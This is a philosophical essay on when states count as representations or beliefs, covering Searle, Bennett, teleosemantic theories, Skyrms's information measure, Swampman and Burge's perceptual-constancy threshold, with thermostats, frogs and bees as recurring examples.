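- "My lawn is thirsty" is figurative. The lawn is dry, and a person in that situation would be thirsty. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality, and he stresses that it isn't a kind of intentionality at all.
- The statement that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty" is literally true, but the sentence has only *derived* intentionality, borrowed from French speakers.

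Searle treats "the thermostat perceives changes in temperature" as a figure of speech, like saying that a lawn is thirsty. He thinks we talk about thermostats this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, and he sees no harm in it as long as nobody takes it literally. He accepts that some cases, such as fleas and grasshoppers, are marginal, but denies that they threaten the distinction between literal and figurative attributions.

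He argues that without the distinction, everything would have a mind. A falling stone obeys the law S = ½gt², so we could say that it wants to reach the centre of the Earth and is following a rule to get there. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts every intentional description that fits, but it is weaker against Dennett, who can exclude the stone on the same grounds that he excludes the lectern.

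Searle's distinctions also allow a position he doesn't discuss. The number on a thermostat's display literally means a temperature, just as a map literally represents California, because people made it and use it for that purpose. Perhaps the state that switches on the heat is literally about the room's temperature in the same derived way, even though the thermostat perceives and believes nothing.

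### Bennett's unity condition

A rule that excludes the thermostat for a reason would be better, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who places himself in Dennett's camp, offers one. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, given that chemical explanations are more general and can be more precise. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, but this makes beliefs a stopgap. Another is that we can look at things however we like and need no justification. Bennett thinks Dennett often sounds as if he accepts this second answer, and that this is how the thermostat comes to count as a believer.

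Bennett's own answer is that we can use beliefs and desires to show what a group of episodes has in common when no single mechanical explanation covers them all. He holds that we are entitled to use intentional concepts only where they do this, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and then brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may get it plenty of food. But we can explain every episode by one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, so we have no reason to add that the creature wants food or thinks it is about to get some.

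An animal might get food in many different ways, chasing a rabbit across a field one day and waiting silently outside a burrow the next. The sights and smells that trigger these behaviours have nothing in common that distinguishes them from the triggers of its other behaviour, and neither do its movements. But in each situation the animal can do something that will get it food, and its movements do get it food. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks this is what entitles us to say that the animal wants food and believes its actions will get it some. We can then predict that it will go after the rabbit somehow, even if we don't know how.

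Animals also make mistakes. If our animal stalks a rabbit-shaped rock, it gets no food. To allow for this, Bennett compares the actual situation with others that are similar, given the animal's senses, but in which food is available. In those situations, the animal's movements would probably have got it food. The pattern therefore covers the animal's failures as well as its successes, as any account of belief must.

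The thermostat is like the sea creature. On Dennett's account, we can say that it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. But "the switch closes when the sensor gets cold enough and opens when it gets warm enough" covers everything the thermostat does. Bennett adds that he isn't excluding it for being an artefact, since his condition concerns only the degree and kind of complexity in a thing's behaviour.

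McCarthy points out that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, even though different thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms. This does not address Bennett's concern, which is with different episodes in the behaviour of one device. And "it turns on the heat when the room gets cold" fits all the devices just as well, without mentioning beliefs.

The condition needs careful wording. Physiologists might discover a brain circuit that is active whenever our animal seeks food and at no other time. The episodes would then share a mechanical explanation, but it would be strange to conclude that the animal had no beliefs about food. We could equally say that the physiologists had found out how its brain produces food-seeking. Bennett's examples suggest a better version of the condition, which is that the episodes must not all share one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement,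 whatever is happening inside the animal.

Bennett agrees with Dennett that the case for using intentional concepts comes in degrees, but he points out that some things can "fall right off the bottom end" of any such scale. Dennett's additions to the thermostat show how both claims can be true. If the device has only its temperature sensor and an eye, we can still say briefly, without mentioning beliefs, that it turns on the heat if the sensor is cold or the eye detects shivering. As it gains an ear, some geography and a fuel account, this list of triggers and responses becomes very long, while "it does whatever it thinks will keep the room warm" stays short. There may be no exact point at which the second description becomes the better one. But the plain thermostat has only one simple routine, so beliefs would have nothing to unify, and describing it in terms of them is not even slightly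 better.

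## Content from function, and whether it comes in degrees

Even if a plain thermostat has no beliefs, its temperature sensor might represent the room as cold. A representation only needs a correctness condition, which is much less than a belief needs. The obvious suggestion is that the sensor's state represents cold because cold causes it.

### Why covariation leaves no room for error

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. Cats usually cause this state in her, but this time a fox did. The theory therefore implies that the state represents cats *or small foxes*, and that Joan is right. It rules out every other mistake in the same way, because the state represents anything that triggers it. Philosophers call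 this the disjunction problem.

Requiring only that the state correlate with cats most of the time doesn't explain how it could be mistaken about them. Frost in a freezer may usually correlate with humidity in the kitchen, but it can't be mistaken about humidity.

Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function, supplies the missing standard. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a damaged gland still has that function even if it can't secrete any. Most teleosemanticists explain this historically, taking an organ's function to be whatever earlier organs of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. Many also allow functions that come from learning, and some allow functions that come from training or design. A state that has the function of occurring when a cat is present can occur without one and be wrong.

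The standard example is a frog that flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This usually gets it a fly, but it will snap at a dark pellet just as readily. Teleosemantics allows us to say that the frog has made a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but defenders of the theory disagree about whether it has.

### Three accounts of the frog

Ruth Millikan's account of content starts with what uses a representation. A producer makes the representation, and a consumer responds to it. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that fires the tongue. To find the signal's content, we ask what it had to correspond to for this mechanism to feed the frog's ancestors on the occasions when it did. It had to correspond to food where the tongue was going. So the signal means that there is frog food there, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

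David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

Karen Neander's account starts from what the sensory mechanism responds to. Natural selection favoured the frog's eyes and brain for responding to small, dark, moving things, which were food often enough. It can't have favoured them for detecting nutritional value, because they can't detect it. On this account, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. That is true of the pellet, so the frog goes hungry but hasn't misperceived anything. Frogs can still make other mistakes, as when those with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's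 hand or even their own limbs.

Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu sharpens the disagreement. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that, on her account, the state means that there are no snorf about. On Neander's account, it means that something is red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would happily join them. It is hard to believe they would do this because they thought the place was free of snorf, especially as they may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one.

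But Neander's account also has a drawback. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories based on an agent's history struggle to assign definite contents while allowing for misrepresentation. Neander gives the frog's representation a definite content by keeping that content close to what the frog can discriminate, but then the frog's response to a pellet is no longer a mistake.

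In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) sides with Millikan on this point, because he thinks the purpose of attributing content is to explain success and failure. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small black moving things that aren't flies, and starves. If it represents them as flies, its error explains why it fails to feed itself. If it represents them only as small, black and moving, it has made no error. Neander could reply that the toad sees correctly but lives in the wrong place, which also explains why it starves. Shea's argument is most persuasive to those who already think misrepresentation should usually explain failure.

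Shea also gives conditions for representing anything at all:

- The system must produce some outcome *robustly*, which means in response to several kinds of input and in a range of outside conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival must have *stabilised* that outcome. Deliberate design can take their place.
- The system must produce the outcome by means of internal states that carry information about the surroundings or mirror their structure.

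### How many things represent

Millikan's account arguably implies that all living things have representations. Critics have found stranger examples in our own bodies. Salivary glands produce saliva and the digestive system uses it, so perhaps saliva represents food. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys return more water to the blood, so perhaps vasopressin represents high concentration.

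Burge objects that once we know what a bacterium responds to and how the response helps it survive, calling one of its states accurate or inaccurate explains nothing more. He concludes that teleosemantics sets the threshold for representation far too low.

Shea's conditions set the threshold somewhat higher. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature drops, it has just one kind of input and represents nothing. If it also responds to fading light, it has two ways of detecting the evening and may represent the time of day. An ordinary thermostat has only one kind of input, so it would also fail Shea's conditions. But Shea describes one that senses both sunlight and thermal expansion, and controls both a radiator valve and an air vent. He says this device has representational content, but admits that mentioning the content adds little or nothing to an explanation of what the device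 does. In his view, the features that make content useful in explanations come in degrees, but a system that meets his conditions has content even when mentioning it is nearly useless.

This gives someone with a threshold view a reason to single out Dennett's first addition to the thermostat, which was another sense. Others have narrowed teleosemantics further. Peter Schulte, for example, adds Burge's own requirement of perceptual constancy.

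### Artiga's defence

Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, thinks the generous result is correct. One of his main examples is the stickleback, whose males have a red patch on the belly in the mating season. A male will attack things with red bellies, and the attack is set off by a single brain state that a very specific cue triggers. On teleosemantic theories, this state is a representation and probably means something like "there is a rival male".

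Artiga reconstructs the objection that such attributions explain nothing as an argument from exclusion. The argument is that correlations and biological functions completely explain the stickleback's behaviour, so there is nothing left for representation to explain. He replies that two explanations compete only if they are independent. If representing *consists in* having certain functions, then explaining the attack by those functions already explains it by a representation, just as explaining a damp patch by the presence of H₂O already explains it by the presence of water.

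The reply works if teleosemantics is true, and Artiga says that the success of the objection depends on whether teleosemantics is true. So the reply can't persuade anyone who doubts the theory. Burge can accept every fact about the stickleback's functions and still deny that they amount to representation.

Artiga has a better argument in the case of Argentine ants, which carry their dead to a refuse pile. Living ants give off chemicals that mask the smell of death, and dead ones stop producing them. When researchers put extracts from dead ants on live pupae, workers took 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. We can explain each removal chemically, but other ants, bees and termites seem to use different cues for the same job. Artiga says that describing them all as representing dead nestmates shows what they have in common.

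This improves on the chemistry, but we could get most of the improvement from functions alone. We could say that these insects have mechanisms for removing dead nestmates, and that the extract made one of those mechanisms misfire. That covers all the species and the mistake with the pupae. McCarthy's attempt to unify thermostats by their beliefs ran into the same difficulty.

Artiga suggests that extra conditions might exclude the worst examples, such as saliva. A signal for food helps an animal by indicating when to act, whereas saliva helps to digest the food. Where no such condition excludes a case, he recommends accepting it as a representation. He isn't worried about vasopressin, since biologists already describe hormones as chemical messengers.

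Even if Artiga is right, it doesn't follow that representing comes in degrees. His view sets a threshold, although a very low one. A bacterium may represent, but a rock does not, because the rock has no producer or consumer with the right functions.

### What could come in degrees

Functions can differ in how much selection lies behind them. Suppose a mutation gives one frog a detector for a new kind of beetle. On the historical account, the detector has no function yet, because natural selection hasn't favoured it for anything. After ten thousand generations of selection, the detector clearly has a function, but it didn't acquire that function in any particular generation. Functions can also fade. The wings of an emu's ancestors had the function of flight, but an emu's wings no longer do.

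So there must be borderline cases, in which a detector is only just gaining or losing its function, and the threshold that the history of selection sets for representation is therefore vague. But once the function is secure, further selection doesn't seem to make the detector's states any more representational. For example, a signal that has helped frogs catch beetles for two million years isn't twice as much about beetles as one that has helped them for one million.

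The number of mechanisms that use a state also varies. The frog's signal goes mainly to its tongue, while a person who sees a red ball can catch it, name it, remember it or count it. Shea argues that contents become more definite in complex systems because the contents of the parts have to make sense together, which leaves fewer possible interpretations.

This may affect how fully a state represents, as well as sharpening what it represents. Suppose that the frog's signal is indeterminate between "food" and "something small, dark and moving", as some defenders of teleosemantics have thought. The signal is still clearly correct when there is a fly and clearly incorrect when there is a hand, and only the pellet case is unsettled. But a state could have so many unsettled cases that it is hardly ever clearly right or wrong. We could reasonably say that such a state only partly represents, since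 it has only part of a correctness condition. This seems the best case for degrees of representing, but it applies only to states near the bottom of the scale. Once a state has a complete correctness condition, it cannot represent more fully in this sense, however many mechanisms use it.

More uses bring a state closer to being a *belief*. A belief can guide many different actions and inferences, but the frog's signal can do little except aim the tongue.

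Finally, some sets of states map onto the world more finely than others. A beaver's tail slap on the water signals danger here and now to other beavers. The length and direction of a honeybee's dance indicate to other bees how far away the nectar is and which way to fly. The dance carries more information, but the splash is no less about danger than the dance is about nectar. A finer mapping makes the content richer without making the state more of a representation.

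### Skyrms's measure of information

If representing were a matter of degree, it would be convenient to have a unit for it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who studies how signals become meaningful, measures the information that a signal carries about a state of the world by how much it changes that state's probability:

log₂[Pr(state | signal) / Pr(state)]

Suppose a room is cold a quarter of the time, but the probability that it is cold rises to 0.95 when a sensor fires. The sensor's signal then carries log₂(0.95/0.25) ≈ 1.93 bits of information about cold. A perfectly reliable signal would carry 2 bits.

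This figure depends on how often the room is cold, so it doesn't show that the sensor is almost as much about cold as it could be. For these numbers to be right, the sensor must be 57 times as likely to fire in a cold room as in a warm one. If we move it to a house that is cold half the time and it works exactly as before, its firing raises the probability of cold from 0.5 to about 0.98. The signal then carries only about 0.97 bits, roughly half as much information about cold as before, though neither the sensor nor its job has changed.

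Things that represent nothing can carry just as much information. If frost in a freezer raises the probability that the kitchen is humid from 0.25 to 0.95, it also carries 1.93 bits.

A signal can score highly even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose a nervous beaver's splash raises the probability of danger from 0.01 to 0.1. The splash carries about 3.32 bits about danger, more than the sensor carries about cold, yet nine out of ten splashes are false alarms. On Millikan's account, these splashes can still mean danger, provided that diving for cover has helped beavers often enough. Calling them false alarms presupposes that they are about danger, which the formula doesn't determine, since it also gives a figure for the time of day and for anything else whose probability the splash changes.

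Shea argues that models like Skyrms's need a further notion of content, based on function, to account for misrepresentation and deception. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, similarly conclude that theories relying on information alone neither fully solve the problem of error nor explain what makes something a representation.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, something with no history has no content. In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a perfect physical replica of him. Swampman walks out, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices any difference. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped any part of him, so on the historical account his parts have no functions, and his thoughts aren't about anything and are neither true nor false.

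Many people find this absurd. In an informal survey described in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, it was the main thing stopping otherwise sympathetic philosophers from accepting teleosemantics. By the test in Dennett's *True Believers*, Swampman is a believer from the start, because we can predict him just as well as we could predict Davidson.

The main reply, from Millikan and Neander, is that our intuitions about Swampman are unreliable. Someone in 1700 could easily have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, but there could be no such thing, because water *is* H₂O. Perhaps we can imagine Swampman having beliefs only because we don't yet know what beliefs are. Their hidden nature would be a history instead of a chemical structure. Biology has other categories that depend on history. For example, an animal isn't one of your dog's puppies unless your dog is its parent, however closely it resembles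 them.

This shows that the historical account could be true, but we still need a reason to think that belief depends on ancestry, as being a puppy does. Shea points out that falling doesn't depend on ancestry, so Swampman would fall off a cliff exactly as Davidson would.

Shea's own answer uses two simpler swamp creatures. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser reaches slightly too far to one side, so the objects reliably bounce off the edge of its hand. He argues that if an accidental change turned Catcher into Misser, we couldn't tell from its current abilities whether it had started to make mistakes or started to succeed at something else. But if it had learned to catch through practice, catching would be its function and missing would be an error.

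This is a good argument about creatures whose only possible standard of success comes from their history. Shea doesn't extend it to a human replica, whose consciousness or more sophisticated thinking might give it contentful thoughts from the moment it appears. So his argument leaves open whether a believer needs a history. Shea thinks Catcher's states would have content after a small amount of practice with feedback, though he doesn't say how many catches it would take.

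## Burge's threshold: perceptual constancy

Practice can give Catcher's movements a function, but Tyler Burge denies that a function, however acquired, is enough to make any state accurate or inaccurate. In *Origins of Objectivity*, he argues that a sensory system represents the world only if it has perceptual constancy. This is a capacity to respond to one stable feature of the world, such as size, while the stimulation that feature causes varies. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote his claim that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient" for perceptual representation.

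Burge calls what other sensory systems do "information registration". A state registers information if it varies reliably with some condition, usually because the condition causes it and the organism benefits from the connection. Plants register light in this sense, and a water pump can register the water level. Many biologists and psychologists call this "representation". Burge doesn't object to the word itself, but he thinks using it this way hides the difference between registering something and being right or wrong about it.

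### Burge's argument

Burge (2010), in *Origins of Perception*, a lecture that Barcellos (2026) has translated into Portuguese, gives a compact version of the argument. It has four premises:

1. We should accept that a state has accuracy conditions only if they help to explain something that correlation, causation and biological function leave unexplained.
2. Accuracy is different from success in performing a biological function, so a theory of functions can't explain accuracy.
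3. The science of perception explains how accurate and inaccurate states arise, so it needs accuracy conditions.
4. It needs them where constancies are at work, and explanations of other sensory capacities do without them.

Burge concludes that the sensory systems that represent are the ones with constancies.

Burge includes the first premise because accuracy conditions are easy to invent. We could describe an animal's DNA as a more or less accurate representation of its body, or a planet's position as a representation of its usual orbit, but neither description would improve genetics or astronomy. Responding to Dennett, Burge insists that representing is a feature of the state itself, not of a stance we take toward it.

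To support the second premise, Burge imagines an animal whose predator detector goes off too often, but whose false alarms benefit it by keeping it strong and agile. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says that a perceptual state's job is "to get something right, not to get something done".

Defenders of teleosemantics can accept the example. On Millikan's account, a signal that helped the animal's ancestors escape from real predators is still false when there is no predator, even if the animal benefits from the exercise. So the example shows that an inaccurate signal can be beneficial on a particular occasion, which is less than Burge needs. He also claims that biological success could in principle accompany inaccuracy at every level, but a teleosemanticist will deny that states with a history of such success would be inaccurate.

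### Working out size from an angle

The third premise rests on what vision scientists call the underdetermination problem. The light that reaches the eye could have come from many different scenes, yet we usually see only one, and usually the right one.

Size is a simple case. If an object of height *s* stands upright at distance *d*, directly in front of the eye, it takes up a visual angle θ, where

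s = 2d·tan(θ/2)

| Object | Height | Distance | Visual angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8 m | 5 m | 20.4° |
| Same adult | 1.8 m | 10 m | 10.3° |
| Small child | 0.9 m | 5 m | 10.3° |

When the adult walks from 5 to 10 metres away, the angle falls by about half, but the adult doesn't seem to shrink. The child at 5 metres takes up the same angle as the adult at 10 metres, but looks much shorter. The angle fixes only the ratio of height to distance, so the visual system must also use information about distance. An angle of 10.3° corresponds to a height of 1.8 metres at a distance of 10 metres, and 0.9 metres at a distance of 5.

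The same calculation explains illusions. If the adult is 10 metres away but seems to be 5 metres away, the formula gives a height of 0.9 metres, so the adult looks as small as a child. This happens in the Ames room, where one corner is much further away than it looks and people who walk into it look too small. Burge argues that a single theory covers both accurate perception and illusion, and that we can't state what the theory explains without saying which perceptions are accurate and which are illusory.

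Burge also thinks that constancy involves different ways of representing the same thing. The adult looks equally tall from both distances, but we see that height from two perspectives. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*, reports that Burge compares this to Gottlob Frege's informative identities, such as the discovery that the morning star is the evening star. Rescorla (2014), in *Perceptual Constancies and Perceptual Modes of Presentation*, discusses this part of the theory.

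Vision science may not need two ways of representing the adult's height. It could instead posit one estimate of height that the visual system reaches from two sets of inputs. Burge's best evidence for ways of representing is blur. A road sign can look blurred without looking as if it had fuzzy edges, so blur seems to be a feature of how we see the sign rather than a property we see it as having. This is evidence that ways of representing exist, but not that every constancy involves them. Burge's threshold could hold without them, since a single estimate of height can still be right or wrong.

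Another question is why a perception is about the adult's height and not the image on the retina. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke*, discusses perceptual content in light of constancies and biological constraints. In the interview, he explains that animals were eating, mating and finding their way around before any of them could represent anything, and that they tend to perceive the kinds of thing that mattered to those activities. This counts against taking retinal images, or philosophers' inventions such as "undetached rabbit parts", to be what animals perceive. It doesn't settle exactly what an animal perceives, because that also depends on what the animal can discriminate by means of its constancies.

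### Following a light

An organism that swims toward light might have receptors on both sides of its body and turn toward the side that receives more light. If the left side registers 80 units and the right side 60, it turns left. It keeps comparing and turning until it reaches the light.

The stimulation is as ambiguous here as it was for size. A lamp of 400 candelas at 10 metres and a lamp of 100 candelas at 5 metres deliver the same amount of light. But the organism never has to work out which lamp it is approaching. We can explain its whole route by the strength of the stimulation and where it falls on the body, and Burge says scientists explain it this way, without mentioning accuracy.

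Burge holds that processing non-perceptual inputs doesn't produce a representation of space, however complex the processing is. For example, an ant can wander from its nest and return in a nearly straight line by path integration. In one version of this, its nervous system adds up the effort of its steps and the strain on its joints when it turns, and the total corresponds to the direction and distance of home. If none of these inputs is perceptual, then on Burge's view the total doesn't represent that direction and distance.

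This is harder to accept than the case of the light. If we move an ant just before it sets off for home, it will walk to where the nest would have been, and it is natural to say that it was wrong about where home was. Burge can answer that the total matched the ant's steps perfectly and that moving the ant broke the usual connection with the nest. But the same can be said of the eye in the Ames room, where the light also has an unusual source. The difference has to be that theories of vision need the notion of error and theories of path integration don't, and biologists who study ants might not agree.

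### Which animals perceive

*Origins of Perception* gives many examples on each side of the line:

| Capacity | What guides it | Burge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, paramecia and moths steering by light | Strength of stimulation on different parts of the body | Registration |
| Salmon returning to their spawning grounds | A series of chemical cues in the water | Registration |
| Path integration in ants | Steps and turns added together | Registration, unless perception supplies some of the input |
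| Colour vision in bees | A surface's colour under changing light | Perception |
| Sonar in bats and dolphins | An object's location, whatever kind of echo it returns | Perception |
| Vision in most fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals | Shape, location and other spatial features | Perception |

Burge (2014) concludes in *Perception* that the simplest animals known to represent anything are certain arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. He adds that they need not be conscious to do so.

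The table lists capacities because Burge thinks that one animal can have both kinds. People see shapes, but he doubts that tasting salt involves any constancy, because the tongue's response follows the food's saltiness too directly. In pain, the hurting itself represents nothing, but the sense of *where* it hurts often depends on constancies in our awareness of our own bodies. Coliva reports that *Origins of Objectivity* classes smell and taste as non-perceptual, whereas the lecture leaves it to experiment whether these senses have perceptual aspects.

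Liang (2018), in *Is Perception the Origin of Objectivity?*, disputes the view that representation starts with this kind of perception, arguing that perceiving the external world, especially by sight, is not the most primitive way of representing things objectively.

Burge thinks that bees and spiders perceive but have no propositional beliefs. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) compares the structure of a perception to that of a noun phrase such as "that round thing", which picks something out and characterises it. A belief has the structure of a whole sentence, and a creature that has one can use it to make inferences. He places states such as mental maps between perception and belief, since they go beyond any one sense but lack the structure of a sentence. So a bee may see a flower as blue without believing that the flower is blue, and a system could meet Burge's condition without being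 even a borderline believer.

### What counts as a constancy

Burge is much more confident in the first half of his claim than in the second. He calls it trivial that a system with perceptual constancies perceives, because he defines constancies as capacities to represent. He offers the second half, that perception requires constancies, mainly as an empirical conjecture about the animals that now exist, though he is inclined to think that it holds by the nature of perception. But if the first half is trivial, we need a way to recognise a perceptual constancy without first deciding whether the animal represents anything. Burge declines to give a general account. He says that perceptual constancies concern specific features of the environment and that scientists have already identified them.

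Burge says that we have distance constancy because a red circle, a blue square and a moving black object can all look equally far away. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr grant that they can, but deny that psychologists would call this a constancy. They argue that in a real constancy the visual system has to separate two causes whose effects are combined in the stimulus. For example, a surface may send little light to the eye because it is dark or because it is in shadow, and lightness constancy separates the two. They find nothing similar for distance.

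If by constancy Burge means any stability through changes in stimulation, he will have to count far too much as perceptual. We can detect the juniper in a gin when it is slightly diluted, and a pain can keep its burning quality while the stimulation varies a little, but Burge counts neither taste nor pain quality as perceptual. He says that mere filtering and tolerance for variation don't qualify as constancy, but without a general account of constancy, it is hard to see why the red circle and the blue square qualify.

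Ganson and colleagues also discuss the fruit fly, which turns to follow movement in the scene around it. When the fly turns left, the scene moves to the right across its eyes. If it responded as it does to real movement, it would turn back to the right, then left again, and never get anywhere. It must therefore compensate for its own movements, which it can probably do by using the signals that control them. If it turns 10° left and the scene shifts 10° right, the two cancel out. This looks like a constancy, but the fly has all the information it needs without making any assumption about the world, so Burge would probably call it computation without representation. Ganson and colleagues object that psychologists treat seeing direction as genuine perception.

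Their objection is strongest in a case that Burge himself treats as a clear example of perception. When we look at something nearby, our eyes turn inward, and the brain uses the angle between their lines of sight to determine how far away it is. For eyes 6.4 centimetres apart and an object straight ahead, an angle of 3.67° corresponds to a distance of one metre. Once the eye positions are known, the distance follows by geometry, so there is no ambiguity to overcome.

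Burge replies that the geometry doesn't guarantee that anything is at that point, and that abnormal stimulation can still cause illusions. The same is true of every sensor. The metal strip in a thermostat bends the same way whether the room is warm or someone is holding a candle under it. If this kind of ambiguity is enough for representation, then thermostats represent too. If it isn't, Burge needs another reason to count judging distance by the angle of the eyes as perception.

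### Whether accuracy explains anything

Even if we could agree on a list of constancies, Ganson and colleagues doubt that the accuracy of the resulting states would explain what an animal does. They use Dretske's test of whether the animal's behaviour would change if the meaning of its states changed. A rat that learns that white walls go with food starts to follow white walls, and it would stop if the food stopped. A bacterium's response to temperature is fixed, so it would swim exactly as before even if some change in its surroundings made the same internal state a sign of something else. An animal with excellent size constancy could respond just as rigidly as the bacterium.

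Burge objects that Dretske sets the threshold too late, because the learning Dretske describes already depends on perception. The rat can hardly learn about white walls if it can't recognise white in both sun and shade. Burge can also say that the role of accuracy is to explain how a perceptual state arises, whatever the animal then does with it. This seems to describe vision science correctly, since it mostly studies how we come to see things. But a critic can ask whether the explanation uses accuracy, or only the fact that a brain state corresponds to an object's real size at many distances.

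Adams and Maher, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, press this question with the example of shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core is too cold, but it can happen when the core is warm. Burge doesn't count that as an inaccurate representation. Yet an error about size seems to have the same structure, because in both cases a state occurs without the thing it has the function of indicating. The main difference is that the size belongs to a distant object and the temperature to the animal's own body. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance from the sense organs should make a state capable of being accurate or inaccurate.

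Burge answers that constancies separate how things are from their effects on the perceiver, which is a primitive version of distinguishing reality from appearance. Adams and Maher reply that an image on the retina is as real as the object that caused it. The image could be an appearance only if it represented things as being a certain way, and Burge denies that it represents anything. They also ask why variation in the image should matter, given that a sphere casts the same image from every side. The sphere example is weak because the image still changes with distance and lighting. The rest of the objection is better, and it leaves Burge with his original defence, that vision scientists find it necessary to speak of accuracy.

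Adams and Maher's other objection is that constancy mechanisms can't correct themselves. If Nat says that the window should be shut, the window is subject to a standard but somebody else has to shut it, whereas if he tells himself to shut his mouth, he can do it. Adams and Maher think that only a system that can change what it does in response to its own errors is answerable to a standard of accuracy. A constancy mechanism that makes people look too small at long distances will go on doing so. Vervet monkeys might qualify, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

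According to Coliva, Burge holds that perceptions are by nature subject to standards of accuracy, which the perceiver needn't be aware of or appreciate. Ordinary illusions give him some support. A stick half under water still looks bent even when we know it is straight, and it would be odd to deny that we see it inaccurately just because our visual system doesn't correct the error. Adams and Maher can reply that the person corrects the error even if the visual system doesn't, since they allow that a constancy mechanism may represent as part of a larger system that can respond to errors. The two views therefore agree about people but disagree about any insect that sees colours and can never discover that it has seen one wrongly.

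### Constancy inside teleosemantics

Peter Schulte agrees that constancy is important but does not accept Burge's separation of accuracy from function. He starts from Neander's account, on which a sensory state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. This account has trouble explaining how sensory states represent objects at a distance. A frog's visual system responds to a fly by responding to a small dark spot on the frog's retina. If the system has the function of responding to both, the account doesn't explain why its signal represents the fly and not the spot.

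Constancy offers a solution. Adams and Maher quote Schulte's summary of experiments on frogs, which usually ignore small retinal spots caused by large, distant objects but respond to large spots caused by small objects very close by. A one-centimetre fly at 10 centimetres and a ten-centimetre object at one metre both take up about 5.7° of the visual field, so a frog that snaps only at the first can't be responding to the angle alone. Its correct responses are all to objects within a single range of real sizes, even though the spots those objects produce vary. Schulte concludes that the signal is about the object's size.

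Describing the signal as being about size is much simpler than describing it as being about a long list of spots, each paired with the right information about distance. The only thing that unites the items on that list is that a small object normally causes them.

The combined view is stricter than teleosemantics alone, because it doesn't count saliva or a plain thermostat's sensor as a representation. It also gives constancy a clearer role than Burge does, since constancy determines *what* a state is about and function determines when it is wrong. But it has the problems of both theories. For example, it implies that Swampman's eyes represent nothing, although they have every constancy that Davidson's had.

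### Partial constancy and simple sensors

Constancy is rarely perfect. Adams and Maher point out that the visual system often misjudges sizes in predictable ways, partly because the size of the retinal image still affects its estimates. Psychologists can measure this effect, which they call under-constancy.

Suppose we ask someone to adjust a figure 5 metres away until it looks as tall as the 1.8-metre adult at 10 metres. With perfect constancy, she would set it to 1.8 metres. If she matched only the visual angle, she would set it to 0.9 metres. If she sets it to 1.62 metres, she is 0.72 metres above the visual-angle match, out of a possible 0.9, which gives a score of 0.8. This score is called the Brunswik ratio, after the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *Stability by Degrees* reviews a long tradition in experimental psychology, according to which what we see is more or less stable and doesn't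 simply match the physical facts.

A person with a score of 0.8 sees the adult as a little shorter than he is. Only a state that already represents his height can be in error about it, so the score doesn't mean that she only 80% represents his height. At a score of zero, her response would depend only on the visual angle. Somewhere above zero, a response begins to be about height, and it is hard to believe that this happens at exactly 0.05 or 0.1. A system can also be constant over a wide or narrow range of distances. Burge's threshold is therefore vague, as his own remarks allow. He calls the boundary between registering and perceiving *relatively* clear, and he accepts that the anatomy of vision forms a continuum from amoebas to people.

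A device with a very simple constancy is a harder case for Burge's threshold. Suppose direct sunlight warms a thermostat's sensor by three degrees, so the manufacturer adds a light cell and programs the thermostat to subtract three degrees whenever the cell detects sunlight. In a 20-degree room, the sensor reads 23° in the sun and 20° in the shade, but the corrected figure is 20° both times. The device is even subject to an illusion. If someone in the shaded room shines a lamp on the light cell without warming the sensor, the corrected figure drops to 17° and the heating comes on.

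*Perceptual constancy* gives the textbook definition, on which constancy is just a stable perceptual response. The device seems to meet this definition except perhaps for the requirement that the response be perceptual, which is the point in dispute. The device also separates two causes of a single reading, as lightness constancy does, and relies on the usually true assumption that bright light brings warmth.

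Burge can't exclude the device for being too simple. In *Perception*, he cites evidence that some of the bumblebee's colour constancies occur in the retina, with almost no processing, and he counts them as perceptions. He could exclude the device because it isn't an organism and has no biological functions, but then constancy would not be the feature that the thermostat lacks. His best answer is that the rule "subtract three degrees in sunlight" explains everything the device does, so calling its state accurate adds nothing. We may not be able to give such a short rule for a bee's vision, and we certainly can't for a person's. But rules get longer gradually as sensors and corrections are added, so on this answer the need for accuracy conditions would also grow gradually.

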